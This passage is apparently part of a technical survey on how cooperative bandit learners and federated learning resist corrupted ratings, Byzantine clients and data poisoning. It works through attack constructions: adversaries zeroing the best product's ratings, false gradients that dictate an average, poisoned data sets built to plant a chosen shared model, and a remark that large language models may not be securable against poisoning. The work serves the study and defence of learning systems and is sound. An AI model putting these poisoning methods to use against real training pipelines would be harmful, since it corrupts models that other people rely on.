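So far, all the honest shops have had clean ratings, and the 2022 paper treats corrupted rewards as a separate problem. Some of the theory still applies if an adversary poisons the ratings at only a few shops. Those shops may give bad advice, but no worse than malicious shops could, so we can count them as malicious. The other shops' regret bounds then don't depend on the corruption budget Γ.

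This argument works only if a shop with clean ratings has the best product on its permanent list. If the shops divide the products among themselves, only one shop may have the best product on its list, and the adversary can concentrate on that shop, as in the earlier example with a single tester. Suppose there are 25 shops with 10,000 customers each, and ratings average 0.95 for the best product and 0.85 for the next best. The adversary changes every rating of the best product to zero at the one shop that has it on its list. With the exploration setting of 4 that Vial and colleagues use, UCB tries the product about 44 times, so the attack takes about 42 units of corruption.

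If no other shop has tested the best product, all 25 settle for the second best and together lose about 25,000. Causing the same loss takes about 63 units of corruption against a pool of 25 plain UCB learners and about 1,050 against 25 isolated ones. Shi's measure of effective corruption counts each fake only once, even though all 25 shops are misled when none of them recommends the best product. An adversary can therefore do as much damage with the same amount of corruption when learners share only recommendations as when they pool their data.

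In the earlier majority vote of ten shops, the adversary had to mislead six of them because each had tested both products. Having several shops test each product would give similar protection here. With five shops per product, the adversary needs about 210 units, but each shop then has 20 permanent products instead of four.

The recipient decides whether to block an adviser only by how the recommended product performs, so it treats a misled adviser the same as a liar. Blocking an adviser whose ratings are poisoned protects the recipient but also cuts it off from whatever the adviser knows about other products. The block works in only one direction, so the misled adviser can still ask the recipient for advice, but its poisoned ratings may lead it to reject a good answer.

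The adversary can also poison the recipient's ratings so that the recipient blocks an adviser who gave good advice. Suppose an honest adviser tells a shop about the product averaging 0.95 just before phase 100, which has 199 customers. If the adversary changes the product's ratings to zeros, the shop abandons the product after about 44 trials and returns to its old favourite. Under the original rule, the shop then blocks the adviser until phase 10,000, which ends with customer 100 million. The same happens under the repaired rule if the shop's favourite has been stable. Neither paper bounds the regret in this case.

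### Advice with a certificate

Shi's answer to misleading advice is to attach evidence that the adversary can't alter. The certificate that a shop may attach to a recommendation gives a confidence range for the product's true score:

score of the verified average ± L × √( ln(2dKNT/δ) / (2h) )

Here h is the number of verified ratings of the product, d is the number of parts in each rating, and L is the limit on how strongly the score reacts to changes in the averages. All the shops commit permanently to a product once the bottom of its range is at least as high as the top of every other product's range.

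To see how many verified ratings this takes, call the half-width of the range ε. The bottom of the best product's range is at most 2ε below its true score, and the top of a rival's range is at most 2ε above the rival's true score. The ranges must separate once 4ε is no larger than the gap to the closest rival. With equal numbers of verified ratings for all K products, the team needs a total of

8K × L²/Δ² × ln(2dKNT/δ)

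The budget of verified ratings doesn't depend on Γ and grows only with the logarithm of the number of customers, but it is very large for short runs. One setting in Shi's simulations has 20 products, five-part ratings, ten agents and 10,000 rounds, for 100,000 ratings in all. The table assumes L = 1 and a failure probability δ of 0.05.

| Gap to the closest rival | Verified ratings per product | Verified ratings in total | Share of all ratings |
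|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 630 | about 12,700 | 13 per cent |
| 0.2 | about 3,960 | about 79,000 | 79 per cent |
| 0.1 | about 15,800 | about 317,000 | more than three times the number available |

At a gap of 0.2, the team would use most of its customers for verification. If all 19 inferior products are 0.2 behind the best, the recommendations made for verification alone add about 15,000 to regret, compared with 19,000 for recommending products at random throughout. At a gap below about 0.18, the theorem does not apply even if the team verifies everything. With a million customers per shop, however, a gap of 0.2 requires about 98,000 verified ratings out of ten million, or 1 per cent.

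Agents in the proof's algorithm share more than recommendations. Whenever an agent verifies a rating, it broadcasts the product and the rating so that all agents can compute the same verified averages. At a gap of 0.2 in the simulated setting, the agents would broadcast 79,000 of their 100,000 ratings, so they would be sharing raw samples for most of the run. This is harmless because the ratings are clean.

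The shops could avoid this by dividing up the products. Each of the ten shops would verify two products, about 3,960 times per product, and broadcast only the products' names and ranges. They would have to send ranges for bad products as well as good ones, because the rule for committing compares the ranges of all the products. Both versions rely on honest shops, since a Byzantine shop could invent a certificate.

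A more serious problem is that the adversary can corrupt the unverified rounds before the team commits. Shi claims that the team's total regret no longer depends on Γ, but the proof bounds the regret from those rounds by what the team would lose on honest data. Suppose the team of ten shops, each with a million customers, verifies 1 per cent of its ratings, spread evenly over time. It can be sure of having enough verified ratings to commit only after about 98 per cent of the customers have been served, and an adversary with a large enough budget can mislead it until then.

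This problem disappears if the shops verify every rating from the start. Each shop then commits after about 9,800 customers. Since every rating before that point is verified, the total regret is at most the number of verified ratings times the largest gap, whatever the value of Γ. The main idea still holds, but the timing of verification matters as well as the amount.

### What a single learner needs to verify

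Rangi and colleagues had already used this approach for a single learner. Their algorithm, Secure-ETC, verifies every rating until it has identified the best product with an error probability of 1/T. It then recommends that product to everyone else and ignores all further ratings, so later fake ratings have no effect. Its regret is of order Σ(log T/gap), the usual rate without an adversary, and it verifies on the order of Σ(log T/gap²) ratings.

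This count uses each product's own gap, whereas Shi's uses the smallest gap for every product. Suppose one of the 19 inferior products is 0.2 behind the best and the other 18 are 0.5 behind. Shi's team would need about 19,000 verified ratings instead of 79,000 if it stopped verifying each product as soon as it could rule that product out.

Rangi and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can't restore regret of order log T if the number of verified ratings grows more slowly than log T. They show too that with a fixed limit of B verified ratings and an adversary with no budget limit, any algorithm can suffer regret of at least order T√(K/B). Full recovery would then require B to grow in proportion to T, which appears to contradict the success of Secure-ETC.

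Secure-ETC's guarantee is for a given set of gaps, and it may need a great many verified ratings if the gaps are small. In the lower bound, the adversary's problem can have gaps too small for B verified ratings to reveal. With 20 products and 2,000 verified ratings, √(K/B) is 0.1, so gaps of roughly that size can remain hidden.

A team that shares verified ratings gets the benefit of pooling without its main danger. Ten shops that share them need roughly as many in total as one shop would need alone.

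Verified ratings can also limit the harm from unverified ones without replacing them. Secure-BARBAR, another algorithm by Rangi and colleagues, verifies a fixed number of ratings per product. If a product's average in a later epoch differs from its verified average by more than an allowed margin, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of that margin. With ten products, 10,000 customers and 1,000 verified ratings, corruption beyond about 1,000 units no longer raises the regret bound, ignoring logarithms.

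That guarantee applies to a weak adversary. Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result for a strong adversary when the learner knows Γ, and leave the case of unknown Γ open. They also ask what a learner could achieve if verification revealed only whether a rating was fake, not the true rating.

A few verified ratings might prevent the wrongful blocking described earlier, although none of these papers studies using them this way. To make a shop reject the product averaging 0.95 within the 199 customers of phase 100, the adversary has to push the product's average rating in that phase below about 0.3. A smaller change would leave the shop uncertain enough about the product to keep recommending it. If the shop verified five ratings before blocking the adviser, most of them would almost certainly be ones, and the shop would know that its own data were wrong.

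## Proofs about federated learning

In each round of federated learning, the server combines the clients' updates, applies the result to the shared model and sends the model back to the clients. A bad client may send a false update, or it may compute its update correctly from poisoned data. Much of the theory is about whether this difference matters.

### What one false update can do

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single parameter, and the server averages their gradients. Nine honest clients each send 1. The tenth wants the average to be −5, so it sends −59, which brings the total to −50. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that one Byzantine client that knows the other updates can do this to a model of any size if the server combines updates with a fixed weighted sum that gives every client a nonzero weight. Most systems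 at the time used some form of averaging.

A client that computes its gradient correctly from poisoned data has less freedom, provided that gradients are limited in size. If every possible training example gives a gradient between −1 and 1, the tenth client can send −1 at worst, which lowers the average from 1 to 0.8. In general, f poisoned clients out of n can move the average by at most 2Cf/n, where C is the largest possible gradient. Some loss functions limit the gradient themselves. Otherwise the server can clip the updates, scaling down any that are too large, which also limits Byzantine clients.

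Robust aggregation is the other remedy, but simple versions can fail. Suppose the server picks the submitted gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. If eight of ten clients honestly send 1, one Byzantine client can send −908 and another −100. The average of all ten is then −100, and no number has a smaller total squared distance to the ten gradients than their average, so the server picks −100. Blanchard and colleagues fixed this with Krum, which compares each gradient only with its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f the number of Byzantine ones. Here the six nearest neighbours of each honest gradient are identical to it, so Krum picks 1.

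### Turning a false gradient into a data set

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that making clients prove they computed their updates correctly can fail completely as a defence, although the averaging example suggests that it could prevent most of the harm.

The paper studies personalized federated learning, in which each client has its own model and the server keeps a shared one. Training minimizes the clients' errors on their own data plus a penalty for the distance between each personal model and the shared model. The main assumption is a form of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which requires that if a client supplies enough honest data, its personal model will, with high probability, end up arbitrarily close to its preferred model, whatever the other clients do. The paper proves that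 linear and logistic regression have this property.

An attacker can use the same guarantee to plant a model of its choice. Suppose the models have a single weight and the penalty is the squared distance. Ten honest clients have so much data that their personal weights stay at 0, and the attacker wants the shared weight to be 1. It can work out the necessary data in three steps:

1. At a shared weight of 1, each honest client contributes a gradient of 2, pulling the weight back towards 0. The attacker therefore needs a steady gradient of −20 to hold it in place.
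2. A client whose personal weight is 11 produces exactly this gradient, because 2 × (1 − 11) = −20.
3. The attacker invents training examples whose correct answer is always 11 times the input. With enough of them, its personal weight approaches 11, and the shared weight approaches (10 × 0 + 11)/11 = 1.

The theorem covers any target model when the losses are convex, the learning rate is constant and the attacker's gradients converge. An attack with converging gradients can bring the shared model to the target if and only if some data set can bring it as close as the attacker likes. An auditor who recomputed all the attacker's gradients from its data would find nothing wrong.

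The theorem doesn't limit how much data the attacker may supply. For linear regression, a single example is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of clients N and its answer in proportion to N², so a basic outlier check could catch it. The attacker can instead use ordinary-sized examples, but the number needed grows as N². In a test on handwritten digits, 2,000 poisoned images outweighed 60,000 honest ones, but the poisoned images had pixel values outside the normal range. An attack with valid images needed many more.

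Robust rules can still be useful despite the equivalence. If the penalty is the plain distance instead of its square, each client's influence on the shared weight is limited to a fixed amount. The shared weight in the example is then the median of the personal weights, which stays at 0 whether the attacker's weight is 11 or 11 million. The equivalence still holds here, because neither false gradients nor poisoned data can move the shared weight to 1.

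Even the best rule has limits when honest clients have different preferred models, because the server cannot reliably distinguish a dishonest client from an unusual honest one. Farhadkhani and colleagues use their equivalence to extend an earlier impossibility result about false updates to poisoned data. With F dishonest clients out of N, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model's distance from the honest average will be less than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between two honest clients' preferred models. This limit is a quarter of that largest distance when two of ten clients are dishonest, and two-thirds when four are.

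The proof does not cover deep neural networks, where different weights can compute the same function and a client has no single preferred model. It does apply when clients train only the last layer of a network, if the attacker can create inputs that produce the internal values it needs.

### Where false updates do more harm

A later result seems to confirm that the two threats are equally serious. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, prove that f clients with poisoned data can force an error of order

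(f/n) × ζ²/μ

on any training method of the usual gradient-based kind. Here ζ² is a limit on how much the honest clients' gradients differ from one another, and μ describes how quickly the loss rises as the model moves away from the optimum. They also prove that training with a trimmed mean keeps the error to this order even if the f clients are Byzantine. A defence against false updates is therefore, up to constant factors, also the best possible defence against poisoned data.

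Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, reach a different conclusion because they instead study the generalization error, which is the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. This error can't be larger than the uniform stability, which is the most that the loss on any example can change when someone replaces one honest training example.

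They analyse a robust rule that looks at every group of n − f gradients and averages the group whose members agree most closely. For convex losses, bad clients add instability of the following order, apart from a factor for the learning rate, the number of steps and the size of gradients:

- f/(n − f) if the clients poison their data
- at least √( f/(n − 2f) ) if they are Byzantine and make up at least a third of all clients

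The table gives these terms for 15 clients, without constants. For fewer than five Byzantine clients, Boudou and colleagues have only an upper bound.

| Bad clients out of 15 | Poisoned data | Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | at most 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.25 | at most 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.50 | at least 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.88 | at least 2.6 |

The proof for Byzantine clients uses an attack that depends on what the honest clients send. Suppose five of the 15 clients are Byzantine, five honest clients send 1, and the other five send −1. The honest average is 0. If the Byzantine clients all send 2, the ten gradients closest to each other are the five 2s and the five 1s, so the server averages these and gets 1.5.

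Now suppose one honest client has one different training example, which lowers that client's gradient to slightly below 1. The Byzantine clients notice the change and send enormous numbers instead. The server discards these numbers and averages the ten honest gradients, which gives almost 0. Changing one training example therefore reduces the model's movement at every step from 1.5 to almost 0.

A client that can only poison its data has to choose the data before training begins, and its gradients must stay between −1 and 1. It can still exploit the robust rule, but to a lesser degree. Suppose three clients send 0, −1 and 0.999, and one of them may be poisoned. The server averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.999, and gets about 0.5. If one of the first client's 100 examples changes so that the client sends −0.01, the closest pair becomes −0.01 and −1, and the average is about −0.5. A plain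 average of all three would have moved by only 0.003. A drawback of robust aggregation is therefore that small changes in honest data can alter which gradients the server keeps.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The 2024 bounds are for honest clients that draw new examples at each step, whereas Boudou and colleagues have clients reuse a fixed training set, so sensitivity to a single example matters. The 2022 theorem is about which models an attacker can reach when the honest data is given. It also assumes that the attacker can supply unlimited data, while every client in the 2025 analysis has the same number of examples. In the example with 15 clients, each Byzantine attack is steady once it begins. The attacker has an advantage over poisoning because it sees the honest updates before choosing an attack and can send gradients larger than any example could produce.

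It is less clear how much the gap matters in practice. In a large system, a third of the clients is a lot of attackers, and the step from instability to worse performance on new data relies on a constructed case with one example per client. In a small simulation of that case with 15 clients, Byzantine attacks did more harm than the worst poisoning for every number of bad clients from one to seven. Boudou and colleagues leave open whether the difference is more than a constant factor when there are few bad clients.

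### Knowing which client the data came from

The server can defend much better against poisoned clients if it can group examples by client. Suppose 1,000 phones each supply 100 answers to a yes-or-no question, and an attacker controls 100 of the phones. In one case, all honest users answer yes. In another, each answer has a 90 per cent chance of being yes.

If the server merges all the answers, the attacker can make these worlds look the same by answering no every time in the first and copying honest behaviour in the second. In both, about 90,000 of the 100,000 answers are then yes, so whatever the server estimates is wrong by at least five percentage points in one of them. More phones and more answers don't help as long as the attacker controls a tenth of the phones. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) uses this argument to show why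 merged data leave a constant error.

The server can easily distinguish the two worlds when the answers are grouped by phone. In the first world, 900 phones each give 100 yeses, whereas in the second, an honest phone has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of giving 100 yeses.

The attacker now has to make its phones look plausible. Suppose the true share of yes answers is 60 per cent. With 100 answers per phone, honest phones typically differ from this by about 5 points, so a phone reporting 50 per cent doesn't stand out. If all the attacker's phones report 50 per cent, the overall average falls by 1 point. With 10,000 answers per phone, honest phones differ by only about half a point, so the attacker has to report about 59 per cent, which lowers the average by 0.1 points. If the data were merged, the attacker could answer no every time and lower the average by 6 points in both cases.

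Qiao and Valiant (2017) prove this pattern in general in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. If a fraction ε of the sources is corrupt and each source supplies k answers, the best achievable error is of order ε/√k. The error shrinks as k grows, but even infinitely many sources cannot bring it below ε/√(2k). In the phone example, this minimum is 0.007. It is the sum of the errors in the yes and no shares, so each share may be wrong by about 0.35 percentage points.

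Their algorithms were too slow for most purposes, and the main one's guarantees applied only when fewer than 1/900 of the phones were corrupt. Jain and Orlitsky found a fast algorithm that works when up to 40 per cent are corrupt. It looks for sets of answers whose frequency at some phones is far from the median across phones, then removes phones at random, with those furthest from the median most likely to be removed. But with a tenth of the phones corrupt and 100 answers from each, the error is only guaranteed to be below about 1.5, when the maximum possible error is 2. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 23,000 answers per phone. In simulations, the algorithm did nearly as well as one that knew which phones were corrupt.

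The same benefit exists when clients train a classifier. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, compare every pair of clients' data sets by finding the model whose error rates on the two differ most. The server keeps a client's data if this difference is small for at least half of the other clients, and then trains on all the data it kept. A corrupt client's data can pass only by resembling an honest client's, and such data do little harm. The method requires a majority of clients to be honest but doesn't require knowing how many are corrupt.

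For N sources with m examples each, of which a fraction α is corrupt, the resulting error above that of the best model is typically of order

1/√((1 − α)Nm) + α/√m

The table shows this for α = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Sources | Examples per source | One honest source alone | All sources, kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
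| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

In every row, an honest client gains from sharing. Once there are many clients, though, adding more helps much less than collecting more data at each one. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that some limit of this kind is unavoidable, although their lower bound has α/m where the upper bound has α/√m. They also prove that if the server merges the data before training, the error on some problems exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than one in 20, however much data there is. For α = 0.1, this bound on the error is 0.014. The analysis does not account for computing time, and comparing two data sets over all possible models could be very slow.

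These theorems mean that knowing which source sent the data can matter more than whether the data is raw or summarized. In the phone example, the server needs only a count and a sum from each phone. A pool of all 100,000 individual answers without the phones' names is worse, even though it contains far more numbers.

Labels help much less if the adversary can reach every client, because all the phones then shift together. The 2024 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues compares two ways of placing the same amount of poison. Completely poisoning a fraction of the clients adds an error proportional to ζ², the variation between clients, while poisoning the same fraction of every client's data adds an error proportional to σ², the variation among examples within a client. Concentrated poison is therefore worse when honest clients differ greatly, because the poisoned ones are hard to detect. In the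 earlier example with ten shops, thinly spread fakes were more dangerous to the median and the trimmed mean, because the honest shops all had the same average.

Differences between honest clients also weaken the results on batches. If each honest source may differ from the target by up to η, Qiao and Valiant's floor rises to 2η + ε/√(2k), and larger batches reduce only the second term. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, consider this a serious problem for language models, because people complete the same sentence in different ways.

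Poisoning is also harder to detect in large models, even if all users are alike. When a client computes a gradient from m examples, its typical distance from the true gradient is about σ√(d/m), where d is the number of weights and σ here is the random variation in each weight's gradient. With a million weights and 100 examples, this distance is 100σ. Honest updates are then so far apart that a poisoned one can go unnoticed. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that a large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure against poisoning, but they argue by analogy with estimating averages and do not prove this for language models.

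### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation deliberately hides which client contributed what. An update can reveal private information about a client's data, so the clients encrypt their updates in a way that lets the server learn only their total.

A common method uses random numbers that cancel out. Suppose three clients have the updates 4, 5 and 6. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 17 for the first and second clients, −8 for the first and third, and 30 for the second and third, the clients send 13, 18 and −16. These numbers tell the server nothing about any single update, but they add up to 15, the correct total. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large number, so that the size of a message reveals nothing either.)

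The server can't sort these messages, so it can't take a median, drop the extremes or run Krum. It can't clip the updates either. A client that adds −1,000 to its update changes the total by −1,000, and the server can't tell which client did it.

Zero-knowledge proofs can restore some protection. They let a client convince the server that a statement about its hidden data is true without revealing anything else. Boudou and colleagues recommend these proofs for distributed learning and cite schemes from 2022 and 2024. A client can prove that its data lie in an allowed range and that its update agrees with a data set it committed to at the start. A Byzantine client is then limited to what it could do by poisoning its data.

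In the phone example, each phone would prove that its number of yeses is between 0 and 100. The proof prevents a phone from subtracting 1,000, but a phone that answers no every time still passes. The server sees only the merged total, so the two-worlds argument still applies and the error of at least five points remains. When the true share is 60 per cent, the attacker can again lower the estimate to 54 per cent, compared with about 59 per cent if the server could inspect each phone's total.

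A stricter test could recover most of this loss. If each phone had to prove that its share was between 50 and 70 per cent, the attacker could lower the average by only about 1 point. But the server would already need a good estimate to choose the range, and honest users with unusual answers would fail the test.

Another compromise is to add up the updates in small groups and take the median of the group totals. Suppose 100 clients form ten groups of ten. Three dishonest clients can spoil at most three groups, which the median tolerates, but five in different groups can spoil half of them. With all 100 updates visible, a median could tolerate 49 dishonest clients. Larger groups give clients more privacy but tolerate fewer dishonest ones.

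### From model error to regret

In a federated bandit, the clients use the shared model to choose products, so an error in the model immediately reduces their reward and also affects which ratings they collect next.

Suppose 100 shops sell two products with true averages of 0.60 and 0.55, and ten of the shops are dishonest. If the server receives only merged totals and the dishonest shops report zeros for the better product, that product's merged average falls to 0.54. The honest shops then choose the weaker product, and each loses 0.05 per customer, or 500 over 10,000 customers. The loss grows in proportion to the number of customers, T, for as long as the deception continues.

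If the server receives a separate total from each shop, the error after n ratings per shop is roughly 1/√(Nn) + α/√n. The shops can't reliably detect a gap smaller than this. In the worst case the gap stays just below the limit until the end, and each honest shop loses about

T × (1/√(NT) + α/√T) = (1/√N + α) × √T

This has the same form as Mitra and colleagues' bound for linear bandits with Byzantine agents. With 100 shops, a tenth of them dishonest, and 10,000 customers each, the bound is about 20 per shop, against 100 for a shop learning alone, again ignoring constants. Keeping the sources separate therefore makes the loss grow with √T instead of T.

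The theorems about batches don't prove this bound, because they assume that every source supplies a batch of fixed size. Bandit learners collect fewer ratings of products that look bad, which can give dishonest shops influence out of proportion to their number. If the 90 honest shops have only 900 ratings of such a product between them, and the 10 dishonest shops each claim 1,000, the dishonest shops supply 92 per cent of the merged total. Weighting shops equally, as DeMABAR does, keeps the dishonest shops' share of the weight at a tenth, provided that the server has an average from every shop.

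Early mistakes can also become permanent if shops drop a product too soon. If a product's true average rating is 0.60 and each shop stops testing it after 25 ratings, the honest shops' averages typically differ from 0.60 by about 0.1. Dishonest shops can then report 0.40 without standing out and lower the combined average by 0.02, enough to hide the product's lead of 0.01 over a rival. DeMABAR and similar algorithms avoid this by continuing to test such products, so their proofs have to bound the loss from those tests as well as the error in the averages.

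Federated reinforcement learning adds another complication, because a learner's choices also affect the situations it meets next. Suppose poisoned updates give a delivery robot a 1 per cent chance of making a wrong turn at each of 100 junctions. It then has a 63 per cent chance of leaving its planned route at least once. If the clients have rarely visited the streets where it ends up, they have little honest data about those streets, and a few fake reports can have a large effect. To bound regret, a proof must therefore both bound the error of the average update and show that the clients collect enough honest data in the places to which a poisoned model might lead them.

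## Simulations of cooperative bandits

A regret bound gives an upper limit on how much a team can lose, but its constants are usually too loose to predict the loss in a given case. Simulations can measure the loss directly. They can also compare sharing rules if nothing else differs between the runs.

### Steeper regret under raw sharing

Shi simulates 5, 10 or 20 agents choosing among 20 products for 10,000 rounds. Each choice produces five ratings of 0 or 1. The results are averages over 50 random problems.

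When agents share raw samples, regret rises with Γ at a rate roughly proportional to the number of agents. With 20 agents, it rises about 20 times as fast as when they share summaries. Regret with shared summaries stays close to that of a single central learner.

The two curves would coincide if the agents had the same error margins, so the program most likely used the theorem's margins, which allow for N times as much corruption under raw sharing. This is an inference, because Shi describes the simulations without specifying the margins or the adversary's method.

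A rough calculation shows how much those margins could matter. Suppose 20 agents use them with δ = 0.05, and all 19 inferior products are 0.2 behind the best. Each product's margin allows for the adversary's whole budget, but the adversary changes nothing. UCB tries each product until its index is about level with the others, so the margins determine how often the agents try it. The table gives the resulting team regret, ignoring random variation.

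| Γ that the agents allow for | Regret with the summary-sharing margin | Regret with the raw-sharing margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 910 | 910 |
| 10 | 1,250 | 5,940 |
| 50 | 2,380 | 21,300 |
| 100 | 3,640 | 32,400 |

Choosing products at random would lose 38,000. Even when every rating is honest, allowing for corruption adds roughly 12 to 15 times as much regret with the wide margin as with the narrow one. A curve like Shi's could therefore appear without any attack.

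Running the simulations without the adversary but with the same margins would test this explanation. If the curves still separated, the margins would be responsible. Otherwise, the cause would be the attack itself. For instance, the program might have let the adversary use NΓ under raw sharing, much as in the proof of the lower bound.

In these simulations, recommendation-only sharing has about the same slope as summary sharing but higher regret when Γ is small. Shi attributes the extra regret to coordination. The extra regret also fits the corrected bound, under which agents that learn alone have higher regret on honest data.

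The matching slope is harder to explain. If isolated agents used the theorem's margin, each would allow for the whole team's corruption, and regret would rise much faster. The simulated agents may have followed a different rule from the one in the proof, under which every agent sends a product name in every round, or 200,000 in all. Shi says that the simulated agents sent on the order of N log T names, about 180 for 20 agents, ignoring constants.

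In another simulation, the adversary's budget is proportional to the total number of ratings. Plain recommendations lead to large losses even when the team verifies a moderate number of ratings. If agents attach certificates, regret drops sharply once the number of verified ratings passes a threshold.

That threshold depends on the gaps between products, which Shi does not report. If every product's five true averages were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the score weighted them equally, the best product would lead by about 0.06 on average. For ten agents, the proof would then require about 880,000 verified ratings, but the agents make only 100,000 choices. Either the simulated products were further apart, or certificates worked with far fewer verified ratings than the proof requires.

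### DeMABAR and its rivals

Hu and colleagues compare DeMABAR with five other algorithms over 50,000 rounds and 50 trials. Agents also share totals in two of these, DRAA from Ghaffari and colleagues and MA-BARBAT from Hu and Chen. A third is Zhu and colleagues' decentralized version of UCB. The remaining two are isolated learners, one running BARBAR and the other Tsallis-INF.

The adversary tries to steer agents towards products with a true average of 0.5 or less. When an agent chooses a better product and receives a reward of 1, the adversary changes that reward to 0, until its budget runs out.

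| Agents attacked | Budget with 10 products | Budget with 20 products | Budget per attacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,500 or 2,000 | 3,000 or 4,000 | 150 to 400 |
| Three of ten | 6,000 or 8,000 | 12,000 or 16,000 | 2,000 to about 5,300 |

DeMABAR had the lowest regret in all these cases. It also beat the decentralized UCB method and the two isolated learners on a sparser network, where agents exchange messages only with nearby agents.

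The decentralized UCB method had nearly linear regret, meaning that it kept losing at almost the same rate throughout. This is plausible because the algorithm rarely retries products that look bad. If the best of the promoted products averages 0.5, even a pool of ten plain UCB learners would stop choosing a better product after about 105 zeros. An adversary would therefore need at most about 525 units to suppress five better products, well within the smallest budget.

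As Hu and colleagues describe it, however, the attack would almost never happen. They draw rewards from a Gaussian distribution with an average between 0.1 and 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A continuous distribution practically never produces a reward of exactly 1. Even rewards of 1 or more are at least ten standard deviations above average, so the 25 million choices in 50 trials would almost certainly include none.

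The trigger makes sense for rewards of 0 or 1, so the program may have used those rewards or a different trigger. The type of reward also affects how many trials it takes to rank the products. When rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01, one trial of each product is usually enough to rank two products that are 0.05 apart, but it can take hundreds of trials when rewards are 0 or 1.

If the rewards were 0 or 1, the attack on all ten agents could also end very early. If the agents chose at random among ten products, five of them better ones with an average reward of 0.7, the attack would use up a budget of 1,500 in about 430 rounds, less than 1 per cent of the run. The simulation would then mainly test how well the agents recover from an early burst of fakes. An adversary that saved its budget for later might produce a different ranking.

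The simulated version of DeMABAR must also differ from the published one. To tolerate three corrupted agents out of ten, α must be at least 0.3. With the published constants and ten products, the first epoch then lasts at least 17,700 rounds, and the second would continue past the end of the 50,000-round run. The algorithm tries every product equally often in both epochs, so it would choose at random throughout. It could hardly have beaten the other methods that way, which suggests that Hu and colleagues used much smaller constants.

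The same problem affects the comparison with DRAA. Ghaffari and colleagues use proofs to compare DRAA's two ways of combining totals, and the constants in those proofs are impractical for a simulation. With ten agents, ten products and a 5 per cent chance of failure, DRAA's first epoch would last about 200 million rounds, or 4,000 times the length of the simulation. Hu and colleagues would have had to choose other constants to run DRAA usefully, and the result may depend on that choice as much as on the algorithms.

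In a separate test on the sparser network, two agents are Byzantine, and no honest agent has both as neighbours. In one attack, the Byzantine agents report misleading averages, such as 0.1 for a product with a true average of 0.9, and exaggerate how many ratings they have. In the other, they add random errors to their reports.

DeMABAR again does best, but isolated learners running Tsallis-INF do about as well. Hu and colleagues point out that Byzantine agents cannot affect a learner that ignores messages, and suggest that the network may be too small to show the benefit of cooperation.

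The regret bounds support the second point, because DeMABAR's bound has an extra logarithm that pooling data must offset. Ignoring constants, the main term in its bound is lower than the bound for isolated Tsallis-INF only if an agent pools data in a group of at least about 16/(1 − 2α) agents, including itself, which is 32 agents for α = 0.25. In a smaller group, using a better algorithm to learn alone can help as much as sharing data.

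### Bad advice in simulation

Vial and colleagues tested their original blocking rule in 2020 with 25 honest agents, ten malicious ones and 100 products. The best product had an average reward of 0.95, the next had 0.85, and the others had random averages of up to 0.85. Each honest agent had four permanent products. No rewards were falsified, so the malicious agents could attack only by giving bad advice.

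The malicious agents either recommend products at random or use full knowledge of the asking agent's records to recommend the inferior product that agent has tried least. The second strategy pushes honest agents to keep testing all 100 products.

Over 50 trials, average regret without blocking was closer to that of agents who never communicated than to that of agents who knew from the start which advisers were malicious. Blocking more than halved the average regret and brought it closer to that of the agents who knew.

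Vial and colleagues found a similar pattern with 15 malicious agents and averages taken from MovieLens film ratings. They selected users of the same age, gender and occupation, estimated the missing ratings, and counted a rating of four or five stars as a success. The films' averages are therefore based partly on real ratings, but the simulation generated each reward and all the malicious advice.

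In the runs with invented averages, Vial and colleagues redrew the agents' permanent lists until at least one included the best product. When 25 lists of four products are drawn at random, the best product is on none of them about 36 per cent of the time. If no agent has or retains the best product, every agent loses at least 0.1 per choice indefinitely, because malicious advisers have no reason to mention it. Giving each agent twelve permanent products would reduce the chance that no list includes the best one to about 4 per cent, but each agent would have three times as many to test.

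The simulations show that advice can remain useful when more than a quarter of the agents lie. None of the simulated teams shared ratings or totals, so the simulations do not show whether sharing those would have been better.

### Attacking agents through their partners

When agents have different products to choose from, steering all of them towards a particular one can require large changes to rewards, because some agents keep sharing honest ratings of its rivals. Simply making agents choose badly is easier. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues present attacks that do this by altering rewards at only a few agents, with a total change that grows more slowly than T, while making as many agents as possible suffer linear regret. They report that simulations support their attacks.

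A small example shows why such an attack may not reach everyone. Three shops pool their ratings of products averaging 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4:

| Shop | Products in stock | Choice before the attack | Choice after the attack | Loss per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| C | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The adversary turns every rating of the best product into a zero. If the shops use plain UCB, they abandon that product after about 130 trials, by which point the adversary has used fewer than 80 units of corruption. Over 10,000 customers each, shops A and C together lose about 3,000.

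To harm shop B as well, the adversary has to make the middle product look worse than the weakest one. But shop A stocks only the best and middle products, so it keeps recommending one of them and collecting honest ratings. Keeping both products' averages below 0.4 would require at least 0.1 units for nearly every customer at shop A, or about 1,000 units in total. Shop B's extra loss would also be only about 1,000.

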